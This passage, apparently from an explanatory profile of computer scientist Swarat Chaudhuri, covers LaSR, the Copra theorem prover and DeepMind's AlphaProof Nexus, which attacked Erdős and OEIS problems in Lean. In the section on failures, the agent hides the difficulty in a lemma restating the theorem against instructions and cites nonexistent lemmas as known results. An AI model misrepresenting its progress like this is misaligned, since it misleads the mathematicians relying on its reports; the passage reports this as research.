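He replies that large models can belong to neurosymbolic programming. A coding agent such as SWE-agent edits files, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to write next. Chaudhuri counts this as neurosymbolic because a neural network guides the search while symbolic tools check the work. He also suggests that language models could help with specifications, since they can already translate some informal mathematics into formal statements.

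LaSR, which his group published in 2024 with the physicist Miles Cranmer, is one such combination. It searches for equations that fit a set of data. A language model describes in words what the best equations so far have in common, then uses those descriptions to suggest new ones. LaSR found a new scaling law for language models, a formula that relates a model's performance to features such as its size.

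The reply is convincing about the value of tools that check a model's work, but weaker as a defense of the original program. A coding agent's output may be readable, but the agent itself is still an opaque network, and passing tests does not prove that the code is correct. If every model that uses a compiler counts as neurosymbolic, the success of such models is weak evidence for designing small languages or readable policies. The main reason to design them now is that some tasks require someone to understand or verify the learned model itself.

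### Copra and the theorem provers

Theorem proving suits the broader version of the idea especially well, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that can be checked this way, and Coq is an older system of the same kind. The checker will reject any invalid step that a language model suggests.

Thakur, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and two colleagues first released Copra in 2023. Earlier neural provers generally used models trained on proofs in one particular system. Copra used GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without further training. It works one step at a time:

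1. Copra shows the model what remains to be proved and asks for a single step, called a tactic.
2. The proof assistant runs the tactic and returns either the new goals or an error message.
3. Copra puts this response into the next request, along with a record of steps that have already failed and, in some versions, relevant theorems from a library.
4. If the model gets stuck, Copra goes back to an earlier point and tries another route.

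For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might start by writing them as 2m and 2n. The remaining goal is to find a number k with 2m + 2n = 2k. If the model suggests k = m, the proof can't be completed, and Copra can go back and ask again. If the model suggests k = m + n, routine algebra finishes the proof.

The researchers tested Copra on miniF2F, a collection of school, competition and undergraduate problems. Copra proved roughly a quarter of the 244 test problems, clearly more than GPT-4 did when asked for whole proofs. With a single attempt per problem, it also did slightly better than ReProver, a leading prover trained specifically for Lean. The researchers then tested Copra on theorems from CompCert, a C compiler that its developers verified in Coq, and it again did better than GPT-4 alone. This test connected the work to Chaudhuri's original subject, proving software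 correct.

In 2024 Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues released a harder test, PutnamBench. It contains 640 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, written out by hand for Lean and other proof assistants. The provers they tried, including Copra, solved only a few.

Newer provers have since surpassed those scores. In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved nearly all of miniF2F, and that December its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 88% of PutnamBench. As of late 2026, neither benchmark is much of a challenge for the strongest systems. The newer provers use far more computing power and training than Copra did, but they still depend on feedback from a proof checker.

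*ProofWala* (2025), by Thakur, Tsoukalas, Durrett and Chaudhuri, gives neural provers a common way to interact with Lean and Coq and collects training data from both. A model trained on the combined data did better than models trained on either language alone, so some of what a model learns about proof carries over between systems.

*CLEVER* (2025), also from Chaudhuri's group, returns to software with a set of 161 problems. For each one, a model must turn an English description into a formal specification and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. The model must then write a program in Lean and prove that it meets the specification. Checking the specification matters because a proof about the program is useless if the specification is wrong. The models available at the time completed almost none of the problems from start to finish.

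### Public views and teaching

Chaudhuri has also taught AI safety to undergraduates. He introduced an elective called Safe and Ethical AI in fall 2021 and taught Trustworthy Machine Learning in fall 2023. In 2023 he held a Public Voices fellowship from the Op-Ed Project, which helps academics write for a general audience. He lists an op-ed on AI "frenemies" from that period and a 2024 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk about neurosymbolic programming, program synthesis and AI for mathematics and science. He expects AI assistants to take over the low-level parts of coding and proof first, leaving the higher-level parts to people. Eventually, he expects the assistants to discover new kinds of software and mathematics.

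His most detailed public argument is about President Biden's executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which, among other things, required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In a Politico essay, *A security loophole in Biden’s AI executive order*, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2023) accepted that the safety concerns were real but thought this threshold was a mistake.

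They argued first that smaller models can do serious harm. Their example was FraudGPT, a service sold on the dark web that writes malicious code. Someone could build a more powerful version by training a modest general model on such code, without reaching the reporting threshold. Second, they thought there were more direct defenses against cyberattacks. Most attacks exploit bugs, and AI could make formal verification cheap enough to remove many more of them. Third, they worried that modest reporting rules might grow into licensing, which would favor a few large companies and shut out the academics and small firms whose work safety research depends on.

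President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody learned whether its reporting rules would have grown in this way. Later events have supported some parts of the essay better than others. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a new Trump order that gives the government early sight of the most advanced models and strengthens the defenses of likely cyberattack targets. The new order followed reports that the White House and industry were trying to restrict access to frontier systems that could find serious software flaws on their own. Defenders were also using AI to find such flaws, as Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama had hoped. But the concern was about the most capable models, which the two had thought regulators were watching too closely.

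## What does he do at Google DeepMind?

Chaudhuri has worked at Google DeepMind in London since fall 2024, on leave from his professorship at UT Austin. He called himself a visiting researcher on his Bluesky profile, and his UT Austin biography later listed him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist. He belongs to the Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, which Pushmeet Kohli founded and leads. The unit develops AI for biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity, according to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*. It produced AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning model that predicts protein structures.

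Demis Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in an August 2026 shake-up that was also moving some teams into corporate Google, according to *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026). It is unclear whether Chaudhuri's unit was among them.

His first major publication from DeepMind, written with 17 coauthors, was on AlphaEvolve, a coding agent released in 2025. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to modify programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the better ones, much as LaSR, from his Austin group, had done with equations. It has discovered algorithms that Google has used in its Gemini models, chip design and data centers, and researchers have used it to improve bounds and find new constructions in many areas of mathematics. But AlphaEvolve needs a numerical score to improve, and a proof is either complete or incomplete,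 so Chaudhuri's next project had to deal with that difference.

### The Guggenheim project

In April 2025 Chaudhuri won a Guggenheim fellowship, one of 198 awarded from almost 3,500 applicants. *John Simon Guggenheim Foundation Names Computer Scientist a 2025 Fellow* (Sinatra, 2025) describes his project as a move beyond Copra, his earlier theorem prover, which can only work on theorems it is given. He planned to design one AI agent that proposes new mathematical problems and their solutions, and another that judges how interesting they are.

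The second agent matters because true statements are easy to produce in bulk, but most are uninteresting, and a proof checker can't filter those out. Chaudhuri sees the project as a step towards "building AI systems that can co-author research papers with human mathematicians."

### AlphaProof Nexus and proofs with gaps

His largest published project at DeepMind is AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs of open mathematical problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) credits Chaudhuri with leading the overall effort. He, George Tsoukalas and Sergey Shirobokov conceived the system and built its first version, and he helped write the paper. Tsoukalas began a PhD in Chaudhuri's lab in 2023.

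The system writes its proofs in Lean, whose compiler accepts a proof once its steps, called tactics, leave nothing to prove. The tactic `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so a prover can leave gaps in a file that still compiles and return to them. Tsoukalas and colleagues call a file with such gaps a proof sketch.

For example, a sketch might derive a theorem from three lemmas, prove two of them and leave `sorry` for the third. Lean then confirms that the theorem holds if the third lemma does, and anyone who continues the work can focus on that lemma. Chaudhuri's earlier synthesis tools similarly searched through programs with holes in them.

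The user supplies a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof and marks the parts of the file that the system may change. For a yes-or-no question, the system can also fill in the answer. Before the system accepts a finished proof, a separate program checks that the theorem hasn't changed and that no extra assumptions have been added. These checks can't establish that the Lean theorem expresses the question the mathematician meant to ask.

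### Four agents

The researchers built four versions of the system:

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Subagents share their sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

In agent A, several subagents work separately on the same problem. Each one is a loop around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model. The model edits the sketch, Lean compiles it, and any error message goes back to the model. If gaps remain after a session, the model adds a comment with lessons from the session, and the next session starts from that file. Copra used a similar loop, but its model proposed one tactic at a time, whereas this model can reorganize the whole proof. The model's instructions include a pep talk about George Dantzig, who thought two famous open problems in statistics were homework and solved them.

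Agent B can also send gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system that learned to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof may return a proof, a failure message or a disproof. A disproof is useful because it shows that the model's plan depends on a false statement.

Agent C adds an evolutionary search based on AlphaEvolve. Its subagents take sketches from a shared database and put their revised versions back. To decide which unfinished sketches deserve more work, a cheaper model compares seven at a time and ranks them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and picks the sketch with the highest value of

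q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the system has already picked it, and V is the total number of picks among the 64 best sketches. Suppose V is 100. The top-rated sketch, already picked nine times, scores 1 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 1.2. The lowest-rated of the 64, if the system has never picked it, scores 0 + 0.2 × 10/1 = 2 and goes next. The formula therefore stops the search from spending all its time on one early favorite.

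Agent D combines AlphaProof with the evolutionary search. The researchers used it for their main experiments.

### Erdős problem 125, step by step

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems. Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and set B contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed percentage above zero of the numbers up to N, for every large enough N. It had been open since 1996.

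In one run, an agent equipped with AlphaProof solved it as follows:

1. After about five minutes of reasoning, the model decided that the answer was no and wrote a sketch with four gaps.
2. AlphaProof filled three of them in ten minutes. The fourth contained most of the difficulty.
3. The model concluded that this gap was too large and split it into three lemmas. The first said that some power of 3 lies very close to some power of 4.
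4. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved all three lemmas in less than three minutes.

The proof shows that the sums thin out at larger and larger scales. Take a power of 3 slightly below a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, and call them P and Q. Split each member of A into a multiple of P and a remainder, a = Pa′ + r, and each member of B in the same way, b = Qb′ + s. Then

a + b = P(a′ + b′) + (Q − P)b′ + r + s.

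The number a′ + b′ is a smaller sum of the same kind. Because the digits 2 and 3 never appear, r is less than P/2 and s is less than Q/3. If P and Q are close enough, the term (Q − P)b′ is negligible, so everything after P(a′ + b′) adds up to at most about ½ + ⅓ = 5/6 of P. Each smaller sum therefore leads to at most about 5P/6 larger ones, in a range P times as long, so the share of numbers that are sums falls by at least about a sixth. The agent's proof uses a safer factor of 0.99, which is enough. Repeating the argument at ever larger scales brings the share as close to zero as desired.

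The lower density is therefore zero. The proof does not settle whether the sums make up a substantial share of the numbers at other scales.

### What the system proved

In February 2026 an open-source collection contained Lean versions of 353 open Erdős problems, from a catalog of more than 1,200. The researchers ran agent D on all 353, with a limit of 3,000 sessions each, and it solved nine. Experts then checked that the Lean statements matched the original conjectures. A solution typically cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the 344 failed searches, which also have to be paid for when no one knows in advance which problems are tractable.

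The nine solutions vary in importance. They cover seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts. Two of the solutions settle variants of the main question. Both parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years, and several mathematicians had published partial results. But after DeepMind shared its proofs, somebody pointed out that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both parts.

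Some proofs were short, such as the one for a variant of problem 138. The variant concerns W(k), the smallest N for which every red-and-blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to N contains k evenly spaced numbers of one color. The question is whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent started with the longest coloring that avoids k evenly spaced numbers of one color, then added k more numbers one at a time, avoiding k + 1. It could get stuck only if the next number would extend both a red sequence and a blue sequence to k + 1 numbers. If their steps are d and e, the number d × e places before the next one belongs to both sequences, so it would have to be both red and blue. This is impossible, so the gap is at least k.

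The researchers also tested the agent on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. Gemini chose 500 from a list of 2,649, avoiding famous problems, and translated them into Lean. A software upgrade ruled out eight. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. It proved 44 of the remaining 492 conjectures, and people checked that those 44 were correctly stated and previously unproved.

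Mathematicians used the system on their own problems as well:

- In algebraic geometry, it settled a question that had been open for about 15 years.
- In optimization, it improved a known bound on how fast an algorithm converges, and found the algorithm's step sizes at the same time as the proof. Chaudhuri co-wrote the preprint on this result.
- In quantum optics, it resolved several conjectures about which states of light certain experiments can produce. Chaudhuri is working on a paper about them with the physicist Mario Krenn and others.
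- In graph theory, it proved a conjecture that a computer program called Graffiti had proposed in 1996.

The Graffiti result is close to the aim of the Guggenheim project because one program proposed the conjecture and another proved it, although people still decided that it was worth proving.

### Where it went wrong

The researchers examined the best sketches from a random sample of the problems that agent D had failed to solve. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even though it had been instructed not to. In other cases it described lemmas as known results and left `sorry` in place of the proofs, but those results didn't exist. Either kind of sketch could pass for a nearly finished proof in ordinary prose, but Lean makes the gap visible and doesn't accept the proof until it is filled.

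A complete proof could also answer the wrong question if the formal statement was wrong. In the first Lean version of problem 125, "density" meant natural density, which requires the share of sums to approach a single limit. The agent solved that version, then solved the problem again after the statement changed to lower density. Something similar happened with one part of problem 741, where Erdős had probably meant upper density.

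The agent also worked on problem 57 from a well-known list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. It solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately solve that version, but a numerical search then produced a candidate counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

Such mistakes were also useful, because an unexpectedly easy proof can show that the formal statement is wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that mathematicians also learned from failed attempts, since a sketch let them focus on the missing parts without rechecking the rest.

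### Simpler agents catch up

Agent D was expensive to run, so the researchers later tried the other three versions on the nine Erdős problems D had solved. The basic agent, A, also solved all nine. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others they compared. Because the researchers tested only problems D had solved, they could not find any that A would solve and D would not.

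Tsoukalas and colleagues chose agent D because simpler loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute A's success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and they expected D's remaining advantage to shrink. The language model mattered a great deal, as the basic agent solved none of the nine with smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

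Two later studies supported that expectation. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose models a few standard tools and a budget of $50 for each of the same 492 OEIS conjectures. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar average cost of about $10 per success. The newer Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100, with a budget of $200 per conjecture.

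These figures don't isolate the effect of the simpler design, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski also didn't recheck the formal statements, so the 147 may include some faulty ones. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, made a more direct comparison. Their system, h1, was a simple loop built at Meta that drew on DeepMind's agent A. It used the same Gemini model, but had better tools for searching Lean's library and testing parts of a proof. They ran it on six of the Erdős problems, and on five of them it did better than agent D at much lower cost:

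| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Agent D | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

These costs leave out searches that found nothing. Including them raises h1's figure to $138. The sixth problem was number 125, where all sixteen of h1's attempts failed because Lean timed out. Agent D still had an advantage on that problem.

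Both studies cite Sutton's bitter lesson. Here it counts against agent D's elaborate search but not against formal verification, since the simpler agents depend on Lean just as much. Moalla and colleagues also found that how well a model was connected to Lean greatly affected its cost and success.

In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that their successes were concentrated in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed. Most Erdős problems were still out of reach, and problems that needed extensive new theory were even further out of reach. Six months later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November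 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude.
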